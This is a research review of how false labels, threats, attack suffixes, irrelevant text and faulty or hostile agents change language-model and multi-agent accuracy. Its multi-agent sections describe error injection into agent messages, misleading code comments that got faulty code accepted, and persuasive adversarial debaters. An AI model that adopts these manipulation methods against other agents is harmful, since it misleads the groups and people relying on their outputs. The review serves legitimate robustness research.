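Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of short texts that two small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, could translate back into plain English. They then gave five other models, including GPT-4o, the garbled texts with plain questions about them. On questions about invented facts, the five models answered an average of 80% correctly with the garbled texts, 98% with the originals, and 54% when the researchers only shuffled the words and added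 stray symbols. On simple mathematics problems, the averages were 54%, 88% and 27%, respectively. The search had therefore given the garbled texts meaning that other models could use, but all five models did better with plain text.

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used a program to delete as much of a few-shot prompt as it could while the model still turned two programming requests into the same logical formulas. Across six models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, the program removed 65% of the characters on average. The researchers then tried each model's pruned prompt on the other five. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, 22 of the 30 pairings produced usable output, and those 22 had an average accuracy of 78%.

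The shortest prompts transferred worst. Gemma 2 9B's prompt, at about 90 tokens, worked on all five other models with an average accuracy of 97%, while Qwen2.5 32B's, at about 63 tokens, did not work on any other model. Alfageeh and colleagues suggest that heavy pruning removes material that other models need but the original model does not. They tested only one kind of task, and the program was designed to preserve the model's output, not to improve it.

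Even readable prompts often lose their benefit on another model. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), a prompt optimised for DeepSeek V3 raised that model's accuracy on a geometry task from 62.5% to 97.0%. The same prompt raised GPT-4.1 from 43.0% to 52.0% and Llama 3.3 70B only from 72.5% to 75.5%. *APO-DD* (2026) optimised prompts for Qwen3.5 9B to separate intertwined conversations. Some of these prompts did worse than the starting prompt when used on Gemma 4 12B. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested 49 transfers between models on chess puzzles. The average score rose in 31 transfers, fell in 16 and did not change in two.

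Unreadable prompts may also transfer less well between models. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, describes unreadable optimised prompts as codes specific to one model and finds that prompts closer to fluent language transfer better. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues cite a similar 2023 result for language models, in which the machine-made prompts that transferred best contained more English words.

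## False, threatening and distracting text given to a single model

Like the fragments in pruned prompts, complete examples with wrong answers can still show a model what kind of answer to give. These examples can therefore raise accuracy, at least compared with a prompt that has none.

### Examples with wrong answers

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, put 16 examples before each question and compared correct labels, random labels and no examples. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on as many as 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Correctly labeled examples clearly helped most models. Randomly labeled examples helped almost as much, with scores 0 to 5 points lower.

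When a task has two possible labels, about half of randomly assigned labels are right by chance, so a stricter test is to make every label wrong. In multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the benefit it got from correct examples. In classification, it scored nearly 10 points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones, but still higher than with no examples.

Suppose the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and one example labels "A moving, beautifully acted story" as "negative". The label is false, but the example still shows that the input is a film review and the answer is a single word. Together, the examples also show which labels are allowed. Min and colleagues changed these features one at a time. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels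 lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. The improvement over giving no examples therefore came mostly from true information about the task, which the false examples also contained.

Unlike random labels, consistently reversed labels give a model a rule to learn. Researchers at Google and Stanford tested them in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). With correct examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% on six two-label tasks. With every label in the examples flipped, it scored 22.5% against the correct labels, where learning the reversed rule perfectly would have given 9.7%. Small models' scores changed much less and often stayed above 50%. The larger models were thus easier to mislead because they were better at learning from examples. Training on instructions offered some protection. Google's PaLM models fell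 to as low as 31%, but the instruction-trained versions did no worse than guessing.

Small models can also lose accuracy without learning the reversed rule. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), the models' answers matched the reversed labels about 52% of the time on two sets of film reviews, which is close to chance. The paper also reports an "override rate" of zero, but this figure is not useful because it counts answers that match both the true label and its reverse, which is impossible with only two labels.

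Giving every example the same label lowers accuracy far more than giving them random labels. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that identical labels lowered accuracy to 12% or less in models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. When the labels were five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words. This fits the idea that models use the examples to identify which answers are allowed, since identical labels leave only one answer on a list that random labels would still show in full.

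False labels also hurt current models when the examples closely resemble the question. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested commercial models, including some from OpenAI and Microsoft, that choose from a list of options. For each text, a program retrieved similar examples from a labelled pool. Correctly labelled examples raised the accuracy of Jev, the model Bodner studied most closely, by 7.7 points on new test items. When 30% of the pool had plausible but wrong labels, Jev lost 7.0 points and six other models lost an average of 12.6. Four of those six did worse than with no examples.

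Copying the label of a nearly identical text is reasonable, which may be why wrong labels lowered performance more here than in Min and colleagues' tests. Bodner also found that mislabelling examples lowered performance by 13.1 points more than deleting them did, so most of the harm came from the false labels and not from the loss of correct ones.

### Threats and rudeness

Unlike a false example, a threat contains no information about the task. In the main experiments on tone, the hostile words also came before the question, so the model could not have used their positions for extra computation on the question.

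In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) used ChatGPT to produce 50 multiple-choice questions with answers, then added opening remarks that ranged from very polite to very rude. One of the rudest was "Hey gofer, figure this out." GPT-4o had to reply with only a letter. Over ten runs, its average accuracy was 80.8% with very polite openings, 82.2% with no opening and 84.8% with very rude ones.

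The four-point difference between very polite and very rude prompts amounts to two questions out of 50. The difference was highly significant in paired tests across the ten runs, but repeating the same questions gives little evidence of how GPT-4o would do on others.

The pattern also failed to reappear. When Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test for a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite openings, 80.4% with none and 82.6% with very rude ones. They then used 570 questions from MMLU, ten from each of its 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats. One threat was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." These are some of the average scores over ten runs, in per cent:

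| Model | No opening | Flattery | Very rude | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Threats lowered accuracy in three of the four models, by 2 to 11 points. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained 1.3 points, or seven to eight questions. But it also did slightly better with every other kind of opening, including polite ones, so much of its gain may not be due to hostility. In the models that lost accuracy, some of the loss could come from how the replies were formatted, since the marking program had to extract a letter from each one.

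Dobariya and Kumar conjecture that threats make Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer but make GPT-5-nano divert effort to safety checks. As evidence, they report that response times varied by up to 40% between tones in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but that model's accuracy fell when they threatened it. Counting the reasoning tokens in each condition would test the conjecture more directly.

Other studies also find small average effects. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout did worse with very rude prompts in a few humanities subjects, such as philosophy and professional law, but the effect was smaller across all subjects combined. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect. In Bodner's tests, politeness, assigned personas and capital letters changed Jev's accuracy by less than two points.

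A small average difference between two prompts can hide large effects on single questions. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". They asked each of 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times with each wording, and counted how many questions a model got right in all 100 attempts, in at least 90, or in a majority. For GPT-4o, the two wordings did not differ significantly by any of these standards. GPT-4o-mini did better with "please" by the majority standard only, by 6.6 points.

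On individual questions, however, GPT-4o's success rate differed by as much as 61 points in favour of one wording and 63 points in favour of the other. Meincke and colleagues picked out the largest differences, which exaggerates such effects, but chance can't explain them. With 100 attempts per wording, the difference between two equal success rates has a standard error of at most

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 7.1 percentage points.

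The largest of 198 such differences would typically be about 20 points, a third of what they found.

When a model answers a question inconsistently, almost any change in wording can change how often it gets the answer right. If a command raises the success rate by 30 percentage points on 20 questions and lowers it by 30 on another 20, the average doesn't change, but someone who tried only the first 20 would conclude that commands work very well. Specifying the format of the answer mattered more than tone. When the researchers removed the line that did this, the share of questions GPT-4o got right in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points.

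### Text that makes a model reason for longer

Hostile text could improve a model's answers if it made the model write more reasoning. Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, studied ten-token suffixes that make a model reason at length while keeping its answers correct, an attack meant to raise the cost of running it. They used two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 50 problems each from GSM8K and ORCA, another set of school mathematics problems. For comparison, they also tried suffixes of ten random tokens. These are the results when the models always picked the most likely next token:

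| Model and problems | Reasoning tokens, plain | Reasoning tokens, attack | Accuracy, plain (%) | Accuracy, random suffix (%) | Accuracy, attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 574 | 1,914 | 70 | 76 | 92 |
| Llama 8B, ORCA | 344 | 1,575 | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 169 | 1,531 | 82 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen 7B, ORCA | 379 | 1,459 | 86 | 82 | 88 |

The Llama model's 22-point gain on GSM8K amounts to 11 more correct answers out of 50, which is probably not due to chance. Even if the suffixes corrected 15 wrong answers and made four correct ones wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. When the model chose its tokens with some randomness, its accuracy rose from 75% to 90%. The other three changes in the table are one to three problems each, no larger than the changes random suffixes produced.

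If the gain is real, the additional written reasoning probably caused it. The suffix adds only ten tokens after the question, and ten random tokens did not produce a comparable gain. But the attack led the model to write over 1,300 more tokens of reasoning, which let it work through more steps in sequence and revisit earlier ones. The reasoning grew from an average of 31 sentences to 88, and more sentences began with "Wait" or "Alternatively", which often introduce a second attempt or a check.

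On this account, an ordinary instruction might help just as much if it led to equally long reasoning. Si and colleagues did not test such an instruction. They tried "Let's think step by step", but it shortened the Llama model's reasoning on GSM8K to 447 tokens.

Longer reasoning does not always bring a larger gain. In one variant of the attack, the Llama model wrote 1,695 tokens of reasoning and scored 80%, while in another it wrote 1,169 and scored 88%. Si and colleagues also fitted a suffix to each problem and measured accuracy on the same problems, so a suffix could carry information about its problem. Another language model extracted the final number from each reply, and the text after the reasoning shrank from 266 to 160 tokens, which may have made the number easier to find and so raised the score.

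The researchers also tried the suffixes on four larger models: o1-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Reasoning became longer in six of eight comparisons, but accuracy changed by only −4 to +2 points. These models solved 89% to 97% of the problems without a suffix, so they had little room to improve.

### Irrelevant sentences and misleading hints

Most distracting text lowers accuracy. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 problems from GSM8K. In one problem, Maria uses a bar of soap every two months and each bar costs $8, so a year's supply costs 12 / 2 × 8 = $48. The added sentence is about Maria's neighbour, who buys shampoo every ten months. With one prompting method, the model used ten months as the time a bar of soap lasts and answered $960.

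When it wrote out its reasoning, OpenAI's Codex, a model from the GPT-3 family, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of 4,000 such variations. Part of this drop may come from the choice of problems. The researchers kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and almost any change to the prompt would lower the score on problems chosen this way.

Comparisons between kinds of added sentence don't have this weakness. Accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was about another subject, such as someone's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was about the subject of the problem. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbour of a character in the problem, and when its number was similar in size to those in the problem. Similarly, passages that a search system ranks highly but that lack the answer do more harm than random ones, because they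 too are related to the question.

Irrelevant text can help if it appears in a worked example whose solution ignores it. When Shi, Chen and colleagues used such an example, Codex's accuracy on problems containing distracting text rose from 72.4% to 76.8%. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8%. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%, so the distraction often affected some attempts at a problem and not others. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that distractors interfere with both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors made models more accurate, including on problems unlike those in the training set.

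Related facts can also help by making a question clearer. In an example from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" and "football" as its top answers. When the prompt first stated that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the top answers included "Spanish". The added sentence shows that "language" is meant literally, without giving the answer. In the same paper, text on an unrelated topic and random tokens slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in nearly all the models tested.

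Reasoning models are harder to distract, though the evidence is less clear than the headline figures suggest. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) selected three sentences that can follow any mathematics problem: advice to save 20% of one's earnings, a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" On 225 problems, DeepSeek-R1's error rate was 1.5% without an added sentence and 4.5% when a problem was counted as wrong if any of the three sentences led to an error.

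The second figure gives the model three chances to fail. If the sentences did nothing and errors were independent, the combined rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.015)³ = 4.4%,

which is almost exactly what Rajeev and colleagues found. In practice, errors tend to occur on the same hard problems, so chance would probably produce a smaller increase than this. Results for single sentences allow a fairer comparison. The suggested answer of 175 appears to have doubled R1's error rate, while the sentence about cats left it unchanged, although the paper's abstract says that this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. Si and colleagues tried the sentence about cats on their two small reasoning models as well. In the four comparisons with the most likely tokens, accuracy stayed within two points of the plain prompt, which is a single problem out of 50.

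Unlike the fact about cats, the number 175 is a specific wrong answer, which a model might check and reject or might adjust its reasoning to fit. The three sentences also made replies longer. R1's reply was more than twice its usual length in 16.2% of cases, and o1's in 9.9%. The Llama model gained accuracy under Si and colleagues' attack, but the extra reasoning here did not bring higher accuracy, presumably because some of it followed up the distraction.

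### Distraction, dilution and distance

Added text can harm performance in at least three ways. Distraction occurs when the model uses information from the added text, such as the neighbour's ten months. Dilution occurs when the added tokens take attention away from the useful ones. Distance occurs when the added text moves the useful tokens further from the point where the model has to use them.

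The formula for the attention that random vectors receive can also show how much dilution to expect. With r useful tokens, n useless ones, and an attention score higher by g for each useful token, the useful tokens receive the share

share = r eᵍ / (r eᵍ + n).

With 100 useful and 30,000 useless tokens, the useful tokens receive 0.3% of the attention if g = 0, 33% if g = 5 and 99% if g = 10. Adding a long useless text therefore does little harm in an attention head that sharply separates useful from useless tokens. Distracting text that resembles the problem is harder to separate because its keys also match the model's queries.

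The tests in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* help to distinguish the three causes. The researchers first put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between a problem's description and the final question. Llama 3.1 8B could still find the relevant text, copying out 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, but its accuracy on the test fell by 24%.

They then replaced the essays with whitespace, which has no facts or numbers to mislead the model. Llama and Mistral 7B still lost at least seven points on every task at 30,000 tokens, so distraction by content was not the only cause. When they moved the whitespace in front of the whole problem, which kept the description and the question together, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Distance between the parts of the problem can't explain that loss, but dilution could, as could the rarity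 of thousands of consecutive spaces in training data.

Masking also removes dilution, because the masked tokens receive no attention. With 30,000 masked tokens between the description and the question, the two models lost between 8 and 50 points, depending on the task. The greater distance should be the only remaining cause, although the unnatural gaps that masking leaves may exaggerate the losses.

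The larger commercial models were more robust, and one improved on GSM8K. With 7,500 to 30,000 whitespace tokens, Gemini 2.0's accuracy rose from 83.2% to between 89% and 92%, while GPT-4o's fell from 87.8% to about 80%. The paper doesn't explain Gemini's gain. The model might have benefited from extra computation at the whitespace positions, which follow the problem description, but it had less need of this because it could also write out its reasoning. The whitespace may instead have changed how much reasoning Gemini wrote out or how it presented its answers. Gemini's scores fell on MMLU and a programming test, so the whitespace did not help it in general.

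If length itself is part of the problem, shortening the prompt should restore accuracy even when the model receives no new information. In one experiment, Mistral first copied out the relevant text and then solved the problem from that copy alone. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7% when the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of essays, and from 70.6% to 76.2% when it contained none. Copying out the problem therefore accounts for some of the first gain, and removing the essays accounts for the rest.

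## Faulty and hostile agents that raise a group's score

Each agent in a multi-agent system is a separate run of a language model with its own profile, which is a standing instruction that sets its role. Software copies each agent's messages into the other agents' prompts, so a false message from one agent becomes adversarial context for the others.

### Two debaters and a judge

Suppose two debaters, A and B, are asked for the average speed of someone who walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and back down the same path at 3 metres per second. A averages the two speeds and answers 2. B might accept this, or it might notice that the climb takes three times as long as the descent and give the correct answer, 1.5. The debaters read each other's messages and reply for a few rounds, and then a judge picks an answer.

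If an attacker changes A's message from 2 to 4, the group may do worse because B or the judge believes the 4. But 4 is easier to recognise as wrong than 2, because an average can't exceed the higher of the two speeds. If the 4 prompts B to recalculate, the group may reach the correct answer, 1.5, when it would otherwise have settled on 2.

### One faulty agent in six systems

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents*, reported gains of this kind, although most of their groups lost accuracy. They later retitled the study *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. It covers six systems with three structures:

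- In a linear system, work passes in one direction. MetaGPT imitates a software company with five agents, and Self-collaboration passes a task from an analyst to a coder to a tester.
- In a flat system, agents exchange messages as equals. Camel pairs a "user" agent, which gives instructions, with an "assistant" that carries them out. In SPP, one model plays three characters.
- In a hierarchical system, one agent stands above others that talk among themselves. MAD has two debaters and a judge, and AgentVerse recruits agents to suit the task.

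The four tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. Self-collaboration and SPP were tested only on the programming problems.

The researchers made one agent faulty at a time and did not tell the others. One method, AutoTransform, uses a language model to rewrite an agent's profile so that the agent does its usual job but adds errors that are hard to notice. This gives little control over how many errors appear. When the researchers asked for syntax errors in 20% of an agent's lines, GPT-3.5 put them in fewer than 2% on average. The other method, AutoInject, intercepts messages and, with a set probability for each, replaces a set share of the lines with wrong ones. It does not alter the final message, so the group has a chance to recover.

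These are the average scores in per cent:

| Model and errors | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, none | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, none | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |

Averaged across both models and both methods, hierarchical systems lost 5.5 points, flat systems 10.5 and linear systems 23.7. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchy to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one.

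The mix of tasks exaggerates the differences between the structures. Programming suffered most from errors, and it makes up two fifths of the linear and flat averages but a quarter of the hierarchical one. With equal weight for each task, the losses for GPT-3.5 with AutoInject fall from 17.4 to 14.4 points for linear systems and from 14.1 to 9.7 for flat ones, and stay at 4.9 for hierarchical ones. Hierarchical systems also lost the least on programming alone, at 15.9 points compared with about 30 for the other two.

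A further test on the arithmetic questions compared a group of four agents that all talked to one another and a group in which a leader coordinated three workers. AutoInject lowered the score from 28% to 16% without a leader and from 36% to 28% with one. The smaller loss with a leader agrees with the main result, but the two losses differ by only two questions out of 50.

### Where the errors helped

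The six systems, four tasks, two models and two methods give 72 comparisons. In 11 of them, the group scored higher with the errors than without them. The largest gains were 12.1% with GPT-3.5 and 4.2% with GPT-4o.

These percentages appear to be relative to the original score. Each item on an 80-item test is worth 1.25 points, so a rise of 12.1 points is impossible, but a rise from 33 to 37 correct answers would be a relative gain of 12.1%. The 4.2% gain on the 164 programming problems would be five or six more correct programs.

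The first version of the paper also reports that Camel's score for comparing answers rose from 43.8% to 49.5%. It gives the same two figures for AgentVerse on translation, where other scores are around 70, so one of these reports is probably a copying mistake.

To show how an error can help, Huang and colleagues print a Camel conversation about a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number. The assistant's code already had a mistake, returning 0 instead of 1 for n = 1. AutoInject then replaced the next case, which returned 1 for n = 2, with one that returned 2 for n = 3. The user agent asked for a correction of the injected error but didn't mention the older mistake. The assistant rewrote that part of the code and corrected both cases.

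The printed repair covers only these special cases. With the original loop, the function would still return 1 for n = 3 instead of 2, so the assistant solved the problem only if it also changed the loop. Overall, such errors did not help Camel on programming, where its GPT-3.5 score fell from 62.2% to 29.3% with AutoInject.

A false message can also keep agents from checking for errors. In another example, a function should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, but it returns "False" where it should return "True". The agents noticed the error when the code had no comments, but they accepted the code when a comment beside the faulty line claimed that the bug had been corrected. Huang and colleagues found that such comments could mislead all six systems.

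### Possible causes of the gains

Huang and colleagues suggest that errors prompt agents to check the work again, as in the Fibonacci example. They also suggest that agents running on the same model can get stuck repeating the same argument, and that a strange message can push them towards different answers. The gains may also come from extra rounds and tokens that follow the errors, or they may be due to chance.

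If renewed checking causes the gains, obvious errors should help more than hidden ones. MAD's programming results fit this prediction. Syntactic errors, which a programming model easily recognises, raised its score from 62.2% to 67.1%, while semantic errors, which look like normal code, lowered it to 53.7%. But AgentVerse's and SPP's scores fell more with syntactic errors than with semantic ones.

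Increasing the number of errors per message also had mixed effects. When AutoInject altered one message in five, raising the share of wrong lines from 40% to 60% improved three of the six systems by two to four points. The researchers suggest that the errors had become too obvious to miss. But when AutoInject altered every message, the same increase lowered all six scores. Adding a reviewer to Self-collaboration without injecting errors made almost no difference, so a second look alone does not produce a gain there, although that system already has a tester.

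Extra rounds explain little about Camel's score. Without injected errors, its conversations averaged 9.31 rounds when the final program was correct and 9.79 when it was not. With AutoInject, the averages were 8.89 and 11.57. Weighted by how often Camel succeeded, the overall average rose from about 9.5 to 10.8 rounds, while the score fell by half. The extra rounds went mainly to problems that the agents failed to solve.

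Chance could account for a large part of the 11 gains. If every group truly lost the average amount for its task, about 10 points on arithmetic and 5 on comparing answers, chance would still produce an apparent gain in about two of the 16 arithmetic tests and four of the 16 tests of comparing answers. This estimate assumes that a group's results with and without errors are independent, so that the difference between the two scores has a standard error of roughly 10 points on 50 questions and 8 points on 80.

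This is only a rough guide, because using the same questions in both conditions reduces the noise, while groups that lose less than average are more likely to show a gain by chance. Even so, no single gain is large enough to be convincing without a repeat on new questions. MAD's rise with syntactic errors, eight more programs out of 164, is slightly less than one standard error.

### Comparisons at equal cost

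A matched-compute comparison could separate these causes. Every group would get the same questions and the same number of agents, rounds and tokens, and the researchers would change only one message:

| Content of the changed message | Cause that an equal gain would support |
|---|---|
| The original message with a request to check the work | Renewed checking |
| A different answer that an honest agent gave | More diverse answers |
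| Reasoning of the same length about another problem | Extra tokens or a general disturbance |
| The original message, with as many rounds as the faulty group used | More rounds |

If the injected error did better than all four, its content would matter in some other way. Repeating the test on new questions would show whether the gain was due to chance. Nobody appears to have run this full comparison on the gains that Huang and colleagues report, but other researchers have run parts of it on ordinary debate.

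The closest design is in *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), where ten copies of a small model revised their answers as a group over three rounds. In one condition, each agent read the reasoning of the other nine. In another, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, and in a third, it saw only its own previous answer. The instruction to revise had the same structure in all three conditions. Debate was never more accurate than revision without peers, although it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In some set-ups, the peers' reasoning led agents to abandon most of their initially correct answers.

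*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports that on questions where a group disagreed, about 37% of answers changed when the agents merely reconsidered, without any outside message. Reading other agents' full reasoning raised individual accuracy on those questions from 42.2% to 45.9%. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time with or without the shared reasoning, and sharing it took 57% more tokens. A faulty agent that prompts the others to reconsider could therefore get credit for changes they would have made anyway.

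Independent attempts provide another control. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared three agents debating for three rounds with nine separate answers from the same model and a majority vote. Both methods generate nine answers. The averages over 23 open-weight models, in per cent, were:

| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine answers and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
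| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

The vote did at least as well as debate on two tasks and about equally well on the third, although debate looks useful compared with a single answer. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the agents read each other's messages. Almost all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange.

Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether diversity drives the gains. They gave agents different characters, varied the randomness of their answers and mixed different models in one group. None of these changes made debate better than voting, and debate among mixed models scored about one point lower than a vote among the same models. This weakens the claim that an injected error helps by adding variety, although these experiments didn't test deliberately wrong messages. They also found that long debates had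 exceeded the space available for the prompt. Correcting this turned debate's 1.8-point deficit into a tie, so a fault in the test can distort comparisons between groups as much as the messages do.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a 2025 proof that gives a reason to expect such ties. The proof shows that debate among copies of one model can't beat a majority vote on average. Under its assumptions, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from one round to the next. A real gain from debate, or from an injected error, requires agents that recognise good arguments often enough to raise that expected belief.

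In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o inferred unstated properties of products, and debate was more accurate than a majority vote when each method used ten calls to the model. Debate used more tokens, however, because debaters also read earlier messages.

Agreement can also hide errors. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, 2026) compared debate with the same number of rounds of private reflection in three open-weight models. Debate was slightly more accurate than the initial majority vote, but unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than with reflection. The same text also influenced an agent substantially differently when the prompt attributed it to that agent instead of another. A fair test of injected errors must therefore keep the named sender the same.

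Extra deliberation can lower a group's score even when every agent is honest. In *Context, Reasoning, and Hierarchy* (Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues, 2026), agents defended a simulated network of 13 computers against a scripted attacker for 30 steps. One agent assessed individual computers, another suggested actions, and a planner made the decisions. When the researchers gave all three agents tools for questioning, criticising and improving their own reasoning, the groups used 1.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens and did worse in all five model families, with penalties up to 3.4 times as large. Unlike answering a single question, this task lets mistakes accumulate from step to step.

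### Persuasive and stubborn agents

Groups usually lose accuracy when a faulty agent tries to persuade the others. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) found that one agent making coherent, confident and misleading arguments could lower a group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and increase agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. The attacker was more convincing when it could choose the best of several arguments or retrieve supporting documents. Adding more agents or more rounds did not reliably help the group.

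Losses were smaller in other tests. In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), replacing one of three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by 2.9 to 10 points, depending on how the agents communicated. The scores are consistent with a test of only 70 questions, on which these losses would equal two and seven more wrong answers.

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna et al., 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of content. In the original group, three copies of Llama 3.1 70B debated hard mathematics problems for five rounds. The researchers then replaced one copy with GPT-OSS 120B and told it either to answer honestly or to argue for a chosen wrong answer, with the same token limit in both cases. By the last round, the honest agents were right 71% of the time with the honest newcomer and 22% with the hostile one,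 compared with 42% in the original group.

The same study contains a newer case in which a hostile agent partly helped. Three copies of GPT-4.1 debated the same kind of problem, and in some runs one of them argued for a wrong answer. The honest agents ended with as many correct answers as in the group without an adversary, but not on the same problems. In some debates, the adversary persuaded them to accept its wrong answer or kept them from correcting a mistake. In others, its presence stopped them from abandoning a correct answer.

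That tendency was strong in the original group, where about 74% of first-round changes led to a wrong answer. The hostile agent therefore helped by making the others revise less, rather than by prompting them to recheck their answers. The benefits only offset the damage, so there was no net gain.

Honest agents can also have a harmful influence. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that adding a weaker model to a debate can leave the group worse off than if its members had not talked. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, which used three honest models, Grok 4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the less accurate of the three, yet another model cited its reasoning 324 times when changing its own verdict. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that models that reason at length before answering are harder to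 persuade, but also persuade others much more effectively when they share that reasoning.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this influence with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed for human opinions. Agent i starts with a belief sᵢ, such as the probability it gives to an answer, and updates its current belief bᵢ each round:

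new bᵢ = γᵢ sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) [ αᵢ bᵢ + (1 − αᵢ) × sum over j of wᵢⱼ bⱼ ]

Here γᵢ is how firmly agent i holds to its starting belief, αᵢ is how much weight it gives its current belief, and wᵢⱼ is how much it trusts agent j. The researchers report that the model closely matches the behaviour of several families of language models, both when all agents talk to one another and when one agent is at the centre.

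A simple case shows how one agent can take over. Suppose one of N agents always insists on a wrong answer, and the others initially give that answer no credence. They all trust one another equally, have the same γ and have α = 0. Their belief in the wrong answer then settles at

b = (1 − γ) / (1 + γ(N − 2)).

If γ = 0, b is 100% however many honest agents there are. With γ = 0.2, b is 50% in a group of five and 31% in a group of ten. With γ = 0.5, it is 20% in a group of five. Adding agents therefore helps only if they partly keep their starting beliefs. That may be why larger groups did not reliably resist the persuader in the experiments of Kraidia and colleagues. However, greater stubbornness also makes agreement harder to reach.

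The equation cannot explain the gains from injected errors. Each final belief is a weighted average of the starting beliefs, so an answer that no agent held at the start gets no weight at the end. The equation can describe agents persuading one another, but not what happened in the Fibonacci example, where an agent read a wrong message, checked the code again and produced something new.

### When another agent's aim helps or hinders

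Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, developed a theory in which agents do more than average their opinions. Two agents take turns improving a shared estimate, and each moves it some way towards its own target. In one dimension, with targets w* and u*, strengths S_W and S_U and small steps, the estimate settles at

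(S_W w* + S_U u*) / (S_W + S_U).

If both agents aim for 10, they reach 10. If one aims for 10 and the other for 20 with equal strength, they settle at 15. If the agent aiming for 20 is three times as strong, they settle at 17.5. Each agent's error depends on how far apart the targets are and on the agents' relative strength. In the full theory, which has many dimensions, the examples in each agent's prompt determine its strength in each direction. An attacker who chooses its examples carefully can reach its own target exactly and leave the other agent with a lasting error.

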